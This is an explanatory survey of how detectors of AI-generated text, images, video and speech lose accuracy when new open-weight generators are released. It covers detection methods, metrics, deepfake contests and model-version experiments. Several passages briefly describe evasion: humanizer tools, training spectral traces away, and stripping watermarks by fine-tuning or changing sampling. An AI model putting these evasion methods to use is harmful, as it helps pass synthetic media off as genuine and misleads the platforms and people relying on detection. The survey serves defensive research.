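# Keeping detectors of AI-generated text, images and voices current as new open-weight generators are released

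## How detectors work and why a new generator can defeat them

A detector of AI-generated content is a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text, image or recording is to be synthetic. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every item that scores above it. Generators are the models that produce synthetic items. They include language models such as GPT-5, image models such as Stable Diffusion and systems that imitate voices. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight generator.

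Platforms, schools, journals and banks all have reasons to run detectors. The AI conference NeurIPS ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on every submission to one of its 2026 tracks and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, according to Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports that Pangram also has integrations with Substack and Gmail. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that moderators, forensic investigators and platform operators typically download a finished image detector and run it unchanged because they lack the expertise, computing power or labelled data to retrain it. A detector that nobody updates has learned only from generators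 that existed when it was trained.

### What a detector learns

Most detectors in use are supervised. The developer collects genuine and synthetic items, labels them, and trains a neural network until its scores separate the two groups. For text, developers commonly take human writing from before 2022, when few people used language models, and have a model rewrite each piece with the same content to produce a "synthetic mirror". Since the two versions match in topic and length, the classifier cannot use either to tell them apart and must rely on how the generator writes. Ren, Raghavan and Garg found that this method was more than 99% accurate on text from the generators used in training, with near-perfect separation even for single sentences.

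Human and AI-generated text differ partly in vocabulary. In the English samples behind *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), "additionally" appeared 421 times in the model's text and never in the human text. These preferences change quickly. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) searched 14,262 papers from a large computing conference for words that earlier researchers had tied to AI, such as "delve" and "intricate". Use of these words spiked around 2024 and then fell. Newer models favour other words. GPT-5 and DeepSeek's models lean towards "via" and "beyond" in paper titles, according to *Beyond Via* (2026). A trained classifier uses much more than a word list, but Nakajima and Mizuno found that the difference between two models' vocabularies is strongly related to whether a detector trained on one will catch text from the other.

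Image generators leave a different kind of trace. Many of them build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers in steps. This enlarging, called upsampling, fills in new values by a repeated rule, which leaves a faint regular pattern. A Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine components, reveals the pattern. The strength of the components falls off smoothly as the detail gets finer in photographs, but not in generated images. Researchers were building classifiers on that difference by about 2020, according to *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026).

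However, the pattern is specific to one design of upsampling layer. A small change to that layer is enough to remove it from the output of a generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading type of image generator at the time. Developers can also train the pattern away. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes a method by Durall and colleagues that minimises L_generator + λ·L_spectral, where the second term penalises any departure from the spectrum of real photographs and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Detectors that look for one fixed pixel pattern are especially vulnerable. *EviDet* (2026) gives the example of a method based on 2×2 blocks, which performs worse when a generator enlarges its images differently.

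Many newer image models are latent diffusion models, which create a compressed version of the picture that the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) then expands into pixels. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested detectors on photographs in which AI had replaced only one region, and found that they responded to traces the VAE spreads over the whole image rather than to the replaced content. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, suspect that the detector they built at the company BitMind relies on similar traces. In a test of 21 generators, it separated the output of every latent diffusion model almost perfectly from real images, but did much worse on Hourglass, which produces pixels directly, without a VAE. Miyachi and Uys caution that the pattern has exceptions, since the detector also caught images from two GANs that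 lack a VAE.

Speech synthesis usually takes two stages. One network produces the acoustic features, roughly the pitch and timbre of the voice over time, and a second, the vocoder, turns those features into a waveform. Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* that most speech detectors have been responding to the vocoder. They cite studies in which detectors relied on silent intervals, background noise and frequency bands without speech, and performed much worse when the silences were removed.

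If they are right, detectors will make errors in both directions. In one experiment they review, detectors rarely flagged audio from vocoders absent from the training data. Genuine speech that has passed through a neural network can also look fake. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector mislabelled 82% of real recordings that enhancement software had cleaned up. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) is more optimistic about vocoder traces, arguing that because nearly all modern speech systems contain a vocoder, a detector that recognises these traces may transfer better to new systems. Both views can be true as long as new systems keep using familiar vocoders.

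### Detectors without training examples

A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples. It uses a reference language model to calculate the probability of each word in a text, because generated text tends to favour probable words more than human writing does. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, compares the probability of the text's wording with that of alternative wordings, while Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related models.

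Zero-shot detectors have no training set to go stale, but they still depend on the generator. Kosch and colleagues note that these detectors need access to a model's internals, so for a closed model the operator must use a stand-in, which weakens the signal. Their accuracy also depends on how people use the generator. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on four small open-weight models, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2% of texts that the models wrote from scratch, and Binoculars caught 93.5%. When the same models rewrote human drafts, the detectors caught only 30.8% and 15.1%. Nakajima and Mizuno found similar results with scientific abstracts. They tested four ready-made detectors, including these two, and each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every language model tested. A supervised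 detector with current training data does far better, so the practical difficulty is keeping that data current.

### Why a new generator gets through

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. Ren, Raghavan and Garg list three sources of it for text. People rewrite AI text to evade detection, often with "humanizer" tools; companies release new language models; and human writing changes as more people use those models.

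Training a detector finds a boundary that separates human text from the output of older generators. Many boundaries do this equally well, but only some also put the next generator's output on the correct side, and nothing in the training data favours those. A detector can therefore classify its training data perfectly and still fail on the next release, even if its developer made no mistake.

No detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on human text and on AI text, can exceed (1 + TV)/2. Here TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which runs from 0 when they are statistically identical to 1 when they do not overlap. At TV = 0 the best possible detector does no better than chance. This limit matters only if the two distributions have actually converged, a condition that sceptics of detection sometimes overlook. In their experiments, Ren, Raghavan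 and Garg could always separate human from AI text almost perfectly once the detector had matching training data, though they leave open whether this will last.

Nakajima and Mizuno's results support the same conclusion. Detectors trained only on a vendor's earlier models went from catching more than 99% of rewrites to 3.8% when Meta released Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model. The same design of detector, trained on Muse-Glimmer's own output, caught 97.4%. Muse-Glimmer's output therefore did contain detectable traces, but they differed from the ones the older detectors had learned.

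The problem is worse when someone is trying to evade detection, because they can respond after the developer publishes a detector, for example by editing a text until the detector no longer flags it. Retraining the detector takes time and new labelled data, and the evader can then respond to the new version too.

### Measuring the damage

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of AI-generated items that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item raises both, so recall means little without the false positive rate.

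Two other measures don't require choosing a threshold. The equal error rate, standard in voice detection, is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes at the same rate as it flags genuine recordings. In *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025), the best detector had an equal error rate of 0.57% on early GAN vocoders, and no detector got below 23.58% on the newer RFWave. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate.

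AUC is convenient for ranking detectors but can badly mislead people who plan to use them. It gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the score. A detector that caught nothing up to a false positive rate of 1%, and everything beyond it, would have an AUC of 0.99 and be useless to a journal that tolerates 1% false alarms. Real cases are less extreme, but the gap between AUC and recall at low false positive rates is still large. On videos collected from social media, Miyachi and Uys's detector had a respectable AUC of 0.822 but a recall of only 24% at a 1% false positive rate. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) points out that two text detectors with similar AUCs can also perform differently at the low false positive rates where people use them.

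Operators stay in that range because a false alarm affects a real person, who then has to contest it, and because genuine items usually far outnumber fakes. As an example, a detector with a 1% false positive rate checks 10,000 posts, of which 500 are fake. The second column of figures shows the results if a new generator has cut recall to 27%, about what Nakajima and Mizuno measured when they tested GPT-5 output against detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier models.

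| | Familiar generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 27% |
| Fakes flagged (of 500) | 475 | 135 |
| Genuine posts flagged (of 9,500) | 95 | 95 |
| All flags | 570 | 230 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 59% |
| Fakes missed | 25 | 365 |

The share of flags that are correct is pR / (pR + (1 − p)F), where p is the proportion of fakes, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. It therefore depends as much on the proportion of fakes as on the quality of the detector. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives an example with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, in which about 16% of flags are correct if 1% of essays are AI-generated, and 95% are correct if half of them are.

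The 95 false alarms stay the same in both columns because the false positive rate depends only on genuine items. Operators can check that rate at any time on old material. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, on essays from before ChatGPT and confirmed that both rarely flagged them as AI. It could not measure misses, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. The platform in the example can't measure its misses either, so the drop in its flags from 570 to 230 looks the same as a fall in the number of fakes.

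### What open weights change

The provider of a closed generator runs it on its own servers, so it can log requests, ban abusers and add a watermark, a hidden statistical mark, to everything the model produces. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explains why these controls stop working after an open release. The developer cannot see who runs the model or for what. Users can run it without the watermarking step, and can remove a mark built into the weights by further training (fine-tuning) or by changing how the model samples its output.

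The developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When outside testers found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI reverted to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

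After an open model is released, people make modified copies of it. In March, Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, counted over 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. By August the count was 151,448, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image generators made to depict particular people. Some took only 20 pictures and 15 minutes to make.

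Some copies of a model are not new generators for the purposes of detection. Quick fine-tuning of an image model usually leaves the VAE decoder unchanged, so the decoder's traces in the images should persist. Fine-tuned text models are probably harder to detect, because fine-tuning directly changes word choice. Ren, Raghavan and Garg cite an experiment in which Pangram detected 3% of the output from models tuned to imitate particular authors.

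Open weights also help defenders, who can run the generator themselves and make as many training samples as their hardware allows, with whatever settings and prompts they choose. Closed models allow less of this. Nakajima and Mizuno left out Anthropic's Claude models because of the company's terms on using outputs, and could not change the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. With open weights, a zero-shot detector can also use the generator's own probabilities instead of a stand-in model's. But the largest open models are expensive to run, and samples only help once developers retrain the detector and operators install it. Hugging Face estimates that active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release, so a quarterly update would often arrive after the busiest period.

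Old generators stay in use because downloaded copies keep working and people keep the tools they know. Replacing a detector's old training data with new data can therefore make it miss output from older generators. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors trained on OpenAI's latest models caught at most 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-4.

Developers and researchers have tried several ways to keep detectors current without reducing their accuracy on earlier generators. A per-generator release gate holds back an updated detector until it passes a set threshold on each generator separately. Per-generator detectors are separate classifiers, one for each generator, that run side by side or behind a router. Automated attack generation continually produces fakes that the current detector misses, for testing and retraining. Continual learning updates one detector on each new generator in turn, often replaying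 a small sample of old data to preserve its accuracy on earlier ones. Test-time adaptation adjusts the detector using the unlabelled items that people submit to it.

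## Face-swap contests and tests on fakes from social media

The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020 was an early large test of how well detectors work on fakes unlike their training data. It used videos, mostly face swaps, in which software puts one person's face onto another person in existing footage.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook, Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge in September 2019. The competition site Kaggle hosted it from December 2019 to March 2020, with $1 million in prizes. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models.

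*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes the data for a contest in detecting face swaps. The organisers filmed 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to have their faces altered, and used footage of 960 of them. The training set had 119,154 ten-second clips, 100,000 of them fake. Most of the fakes were made with an autoencoder, the method that public face-swapping software used at the time. One network learns to compress the faces of two people, and two others each learn to rebuild one person's face from the compressed version. Feeding person A's compressed face to person B's network produces the swap.

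Participants could check their progress on a public test set of 4,000 clips. It included people who were not in the training data and some fakes made with StyleGAN, a generator also absent from that data. The organisers edited about 79% of the clips, for example by blurring or rotating them or adding overlays. They awarded prizes based on results on a hidden set of 10,000 clips. Half of these were staged like the rest of the dataset, but with new actors and some new edits, such as a dog-face filter. The other half came from the internet.

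The best model on the public set was 82.56% accurate, and the winner on the hidden set, by Selim Seferbekov, was 65.18% accurate. Because these are different models, the 17-point gap does not measure how much any one detector's accuracy fell. Seferbekov's model had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the eventual runner-up had ranked 37th. Some participants had probably tuned their models to the public set.

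Meta presented the hidden set as a test on unfamiliar deepfake techniques, but the make-up of the data only partly supports this. The organisers deliberately held back only one generator, StyleGAN, from training, and it appeared in the public set but not in the staged half of the hidden set. StyleGAN was also a weak test, since Dolhansky and colleagues judged its swaps the worst of any method they used.

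The contest ranked models by log loss, the average of −[y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine clip, and p is the model's estimate of the probability that the clip is fake. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores about 0.69. Seferbekov's winning model scored 0.198 on the staged half of the hidden set, so new faces and new edits did it little harm. On the internet half it scored 0.661, barely better than always answering 50%. The best models could still rank internet clips to some extent, with an AUC of 0.734. But to catch 90% of the internet fakes, the winning model had to flag so many genuine clips that only 54% of its flags were right.

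Internet video differed from the training data in its generators, cameras, compression and subjects, so nobody can tell from these scores which difference mattered most.

### Fakes that circulated in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses suspicious media collected online rather than staged footage. The media came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service where journalists, and later the public, could submit items for checking, and from X posts that users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

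Seven people labelled the items, mainly by tracing the original source or finding a professional fact-check, and excluded any they could not settle. When the team leader rechecked a 10% sample, the new labels differed from the originals on 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio and 9% of images. Most disagreements involved the "unknown" label, and few were between real and fake. Chandra and colleagues therefore think a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy.

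Chandra and colleagues then ran three well-known open-source detectors for each medium, unmodified. The first two columns of figures below show averages over those three detectors. The next column shows the average after they fine-tuned the detectors (trained them further) on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest.

| Medium | AUC on the detectors' original test sets | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after fine-tuning | AUC of the best commercial detector |
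|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These are relative losses, and the paper's detailed figures imply about 41% for video. Either way, the detectors did little better than guessing, since a 50% loss from a perfect AUC of 1 leaves 0.5, which is chance.

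Commercial models did better. Chandra and colleagues tested the December 2024 versions of 22 models from seven companies, under contracts that kept each company's scores anonymous. The best models were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. Quality varied a lot, and the third-best video model was only 59% accurate.

Fine-tuning closed most of the distance for audio and some of it for video. One open-source video detector, GenConViT, went from an AUC of 0.63 to 0.82, slightly above the best commercial product, though its accuracy was slightly lower. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' advantage may lie mainly in better training data. For images, fine-tuning hardly helped, probably because 60% of 1,975 images is too few. (The paper gives two different results for one fine-tuned image detector, NPR: 0.73 in one place and 0.55 in another. The table above uses 0.55,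 which fits the small average gain that Chandra and colleagues report.)

People often sent TrueMedia.org items they could not judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder to classify than an ordinary social media feed. The audio scores probably overstate the commercial detectors' accuracy, because labellers who could not trace a recording called it fake only if they could hear something wrong and at least two commercial detectors also rated it fake. The fine-tuned detectors were trained and tested on items from the same year and the same sources, which made their test easier. Their gain shows what matching data can do, but gives little indication of how long it would last.

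The error analysis partly separates the causes. Two of the unmodified video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, the newer kind of generator, than on other videos. Fine-tuning cut that deficit to 5.4%. For videos with a mix of real and fake faces, it cut the deficit from 31% to about 17%. But for videos where the manipulation was outside the face, such as an altered object or place, the deficit grew from 17.4% to 35.5%. So training on recent examples largely fixed the problem of new generators, but not the problem of detectors that analyse only faces. In audio, background music raised the rate of missed fakes by 26%.

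### Separating new generators from other changes

Xiong, Patel and colleagues (2025) built *TalkingHeadBench*, a controlled test that changes one thing at a time. It uses talking-head videos, in which a generator animates a still portrait to match a recording or another person's movements. They made the videos with six open-source generators and discarded most of the output because of visible flaws. To make the collection harder for detectors, they also removed any video that four existing detectors all flagged with high confidence. This left 2,994 fakes, including 66 from MAGI-1 and 10 from Hallo3, two newer generators whose videos they kept out of training.

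Xiong and colleagues trained seven detectors and tested them on new faces from familiar generators, familiar faces from an unseen generator, and new faces from an unseen generator. The table gives the share of fakes that TALL, the best detector overall, caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Test generator | New faces | New generator | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AniPortrait (driven by audio) | 100% | 98% | 99% |
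| AniPortrait (driven by video) | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Hallo | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Hallo2 | 98% | 81% | 82% |
| LivePortrait | 96% | 98% | 92% |
| EMOPortraits | 98% | 40% | 48% |

TALL performed almost as well on new faces as on familiar ones. Its performance also barely dropped on four of the six new generators, but it lost more than half its recall on EMOPortraits, which an average over generators would hide. One likely reason for the good results is that the training data included fakes from close variants of several "new" generators. For example, when Xiong and colleagues held out one version of AniPortrait, they kept the other in the training data.

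TALL had an AUC of 0.97 on EMOPortraits even when both the faces and the generator were new, but it missed half the fakes at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Other detectors had larger gaps between AUC and recall. DeepFake-Adapter had an AUC of 0.99 on new faces from the audio-driven AniPortrait but caught 6% of the fakes at the same false positive rate. These recall figures are unstable because Xiong and colleagues selected 1,600 genuine videos. A false positive rate of 0.1% therefore allows one or two false alarms at most, and a single unusual genuine video can change the threshold a lot.

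The best detectors reportedly kept their high scores on MAGI-1 and Hallo3. But there were only ten clips from Hallo3, so one missed fake changes recall by ten points, and this is weak evidence that the detectors had learned something general.

Poor image quality may also cause detectors to fail. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 337 participants that tested this. The organisers damaged face swaps and similarly manipulated images with noise, blur, compression and semi-transparent overlays. Entrants had 24 hours to process a public test set, and the organisers then ran the best entries themselves on a private set with one more manipulation method and two more kinds of damage. The winner's AUC was 0.922 on the public set and 0.917 on the private one. Weaker entries tended to lose more, and the seventh-placed team's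 AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.762.

The leading teams trained on images they had damaged in many ways, which seems to work. An AUC of 0.92 on badly degraded pictures is far above the 0.54 that open-source image detectors scored on Deepfake-Eval-2024, so poor image quality alone probably doesn't explain their drop in performance there. The comparison is rough, because the contest had no undamaged version of the same images for comparison and its entrants knew roughly what to expect.

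In another 2026 contest, the deepfake task at ImageCLEF, teams both made fakes and tried to detect them. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that one team's detector was 99.4% accurate on the organisers' fakes and 88.2% accurate on participants' fakes. The team attributes the drop mostly to differences in how the two sets of images were generated, and adds that some participants may have edited theirs to evade detection. The detector's final score was only 0.699, which, given the organisers' weights, implies that it correctly classified only about 54% of the genuine images and flagged the rest as fake.

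Contests have also moved beyond faces. The *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) has 450,000 training images and 200,000 hidden test images, with changes to objects, text and scene layout as well as people, and entrants must explain each verdict in words. A second NTIRE contest, on AI-generated images in general, attracted more than 500 registered participants. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) concludes that the problem "is not yet solved".

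### Whether benchmarks measure forensic skill

All of these results rest on the assumption that a high benchmark score reflects some skill at spotting traces of manipulation. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* They took large models that other researchers had trained on ordinary video, images or speech, without deepfake labels, and kept the models' weights fixed. Each model turns an item into a list of numbers, z. Pagon and colleagues then fitted a linear probe, a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers, w·z + b, and applies a cut-off. If the probe does nearly as well as a specialised detector, they argue, the benchmark mostly rewards a general understanding of the medium.

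The probe did nearly as well as the best specialised detectors. On a video benchmark with 31 generators, after training on genuine videos and fakes from a single generator, it had an AUC of 0.885, against 0.898 for the best specialised detector. On Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of faces manipulated by 22 methods, it reached 0.797, against 0.830 for the best detector, and beat the other seven listed. On speech data from the 2019 ASVspoof contest, its equal error rate was 4.78%, against 4.04% for the best single entry.

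To learn why the probe did better on some generators than others, Pagon and colleagues also used the frozen model's numerical representations to measure how far each generator's output lay from the genuine and the fake training items. The probe did better on generators whose output was closer to the training fakes, and in video this closeness predicted the order of its scores with a rank correlation of up to 0.94. A benchmark can thus list dozens of generators even though many of them produce fakes similar to those the detector was trained on. That would also explain why TALL did so well on most of its "new" generators.

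The audit is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that specialised detectors learn nothing. Pagon and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer of each frozen model and highlighted the layer with the best test score, which inflates the probe's result. On Celeb-DF++ the same type of probe had an AUC of 0.797 at layer 6 and 0.483 at layer 11. A general-purpose model may also pick up real traces of generation, in which case the probe is a decent detector. Operators need to know whether a detector also works on fakes from other sources.

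Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*. Their detector, GenD, starts from the same kind of general-purpose image model and adjusts only 0.03% of its parameters. The training objective adds two weighted terms to the classification loss. The alignment term pulls items of the same class together, and the uniformity term spreads items across the available space. They trained GenD on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection with four manipulation methods, and tested it on 14 other collections from 2019 to 2025. Its three versions averaged AUCs of 0.912 to 0.916, against about 0.885 for two strong competing detectors.

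Plain linear probes on the same three image models averaged only 0.71 to 0.76, so a little specialised training raised the average by 0.15 or more. This gap is much larger than the one Pagon and colleagues found. But Yermakov and colleagues used only each model's final output, and might have narrowed their gap by searching for the best layer.

Two of their findings bear on how to keep a detector current. Training on pairs, where each fake comes from a genuine video that is also in the training set, raised the average AUC from 0.853 to 0.900. Developers of text detectors use synthetic mirrors for the same reason. A detector trained only on a 2025 collection did well on that collection but poorly on several older ones, while the one trained on the 2019 data held up across the years. Replacing old training data with newer data therefore does not necessarily improve a detector.

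GenD's average performance is weaker at the low false positive rates operators need. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 47% to 50% of fakes on average, and 16% to 30% on Celeb-DF++. When Yermakov and colleagues reviewed its 300 worst errors, they found groups of Black and Asian people and people with glasses. They also say it would have to be completely retrained for new forgery methods.

In September 2026 a team that includes two of GenD's developers published a harder test. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) contains 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking in public, and 2,420 fakes made with seven recent video generators. Alibaba's Wan 2.2, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Lightricks's LTX 2.3 have open weights. The team wrote a text prompt from each real clip, gave it to the different generators, and converted every clip to the same length, resolution and format.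 This removes most differences in subject matter and compression.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++. Their AUCs were between 0.76 and 0.94 on Celeb-DF++ and between 0.44 and 0.70 on the new clips. The three versions of GenD fell from 0.83–0.90 to 0.54–0.70, though one of them still scored highest on the new clips. People also did worse on the new fakes, catching 52.6% of them compared with 74.5% of those in Celeb-DF++.

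GenD had generalised across many collections of face-swap and lip-sync fakes, which alter a face inside a real video. The generators in DF26 are newer and produce the whole scene. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed to the fall in GenD's scores.

Fakes from open-weight generators were easier to detect. Shykula and colleagues broke down the results for two of the detectors, which had AUCs of 0.57 and 0.71 on open-weight generators and 0.35 and 0.48 on closed ones such as Google's Veo 3.1. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate fakes as more genuine than real clips. The gap is slightly exaggerated because only the open-weight generators produced clips of official statements, the type of scene on which both detectors did best. But users also rated the closed generators higher for quality, which may be a simpler explanation for the gap.

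## Detecting 23 versions of language models in scientific abstracts

Most of the face-swap tests changed several things at once, so it was hard to tell how much the new generator contributed to a detector's failure. Nakajima and Mizuno changed only the language model. They took 4,000 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published between 2009 and 2018, years before ChatGPT, and had 23 versions of language models rewrite each one. Fourteen versions came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta, with release dates from June 2023 to August 2026.

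### The experiment

Nakajima and Mizuno gave every model the same two prompts, one to compress an abstract into bullet points and one to expand those points into a new abstract of no more than 250 words. After discarding 47 outputs that were empty or cut off, they had 91,953 rewrites. These stayed close to the originals in meaning. On a similarity scale where two unrelated abstracts averaged 0.11, a rewrite and its original averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the model.

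The human abstracts came from a database that stores plain characters, while the models produced curved quotation marks, long dashes and proper subscripts. A detector could have scored well using typography alone, so Nakajima and Mizuno converted all the texts to the same plain characters.

Each detector was a copy of RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned to separate human abstracts from rewrites. The training set had 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each, and the test set came from another 791 papers. The researchers set the threshold so that each detector flagged 1% of human abstracts from a separate pool, and they repeated everything over ten random splits of the papers.

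They then simulated four ways for a journal to maintain its detector when a vendor releases a new version:

- Train on rewrites by the new version itself.
- Train on the new version and all of the vendor's earlier ones.
- Train on the earlier versions only. This is the usual position just after a release, before anyone has collected samples.
- Train once on the vendor's oldest version in the study and never update.

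### Two sudden failures

Detectors trained on the new version itself had a median recall of 99.9% across the 23 versions. Adding the earlier versions to the training data barely changed this (99.3%).

Each vendor's oldest version has no predecessor, so a detector trained only on earlier versions could be tested on 20 of the 23. It caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of those 20. Recall was 99.2% on Llama 4, even though that was Meta's first model in the study with a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only part of the network processes each word. But recall was only 26.6% on GPT-5 and 3.8% on Muse-Glimmer, the open-weight model that Meta released after Llama 4. Good results on several successive versions are therefore weak evidence that the detector will work on the next one.

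A detector's age was also a poor guide to how well it caught newer models. A detector frozen at GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards. One frozen at Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, released almost two years later.

Detectors failed on older versions of a vendor's models nearly as often as on newer ones. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of versions from the same vendor. In 47 pairs, the detector trained on the older version missed more than half of the newer version's rewrites, and in 41 the detector trained on the newer version missed more than half of the older version's. Detectors sometimes worked much better across vendors. One trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of about the same age.

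Nakajima and Mizuno repeated the test of GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer in several ways. They moved the threshold, tried two simpler prompts on a sample of 500 abstracts, and replaced RoBERTa with a detector that only counts how often each word occurs in human and AI sentences. In every case the detector had trained only on the vendor's earlier versions.

| Test | GPT-5 rewrites caught | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught |
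|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (1% false positives) | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| 5% false positives | 57.9% | 14.0% |
| 0.5% false positives | 19.0% | 2.2% |
| Word-counting detector | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Main prompts, 500 abstracts | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| "Rewrite in an academic language" prompt, 500 abstracts | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| "Improve the clarity and coherence" prompt, 500 abstracts | 7.9% | 7.1% |

Accepting five times as many false alarms would have recovered about half of the GPT-5 rewrites and very few of those by Muse-Glimmer.

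Two other studies of successive model versions found more gradual losses. David's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, used four OpenAI models and four Anthropic models. The models wrote news stories, fiction and academic text from a title, prompt or summary instead of rewriting human work. David fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on text from each model in turn. The table shows recall for the OpenAI models at a 1% false positive rate, with the oldest model first.

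| Trained on | Tested on GPT-3.5 | Tested on GPT-4o | Tested on GPT-4.1 | Tested on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

Recall mostly falls step by step as the models get further apart. David concludes that detectors trained on new models transfer better to old ones than the reverse. This holds at the extremes of this table, where recall was 56% from new to old and 22% from old to new, but not between the oldest and newest Claude models, where it was 48% and 58%. The training sets also differed in size, from 667 examples per type of writing for GPT-4.1 to about 4,000 for the two oldest OpenAI models, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

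*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 detectors on 29 versions of seven model families, nearly all from before 2025. Most updates lowered a detector's AUC by a few hundredths. The largest drop it found after an official update was for Fast-DetectGPT on Anthropic's small Haiku model, from an AUC of 0.91 on the March 2024 version to 0.65 on the October version. On the same pair, the AUC of RADAR, a supervised detector, fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. A release that greatly weakens one detector may therefore barely affect another.

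Neither study includes GPT-5 or anything later, which is probably the main reason they found no collapse as sudden as Muse-Glimmer's. EvoBench may also understate some of the damage because it uses AUC. On academic text by GPT-4.1, David measured an AUC of 0.93 for the zero-shot detector Binoculars but a recall of 0% at a 1% false positive rate.

EvoBench also covers models that other developers have modified, which matters for open-weight models. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.95 on Meta's LLaMA-2 chat model, 0.87 on a copy fine-tuned for mathematics and 0.61 on one pruned copy, which had been shrunk by removing parts of the network. RADAR did slightly better on that pruned copy than on the original (0.79 against 0.74).

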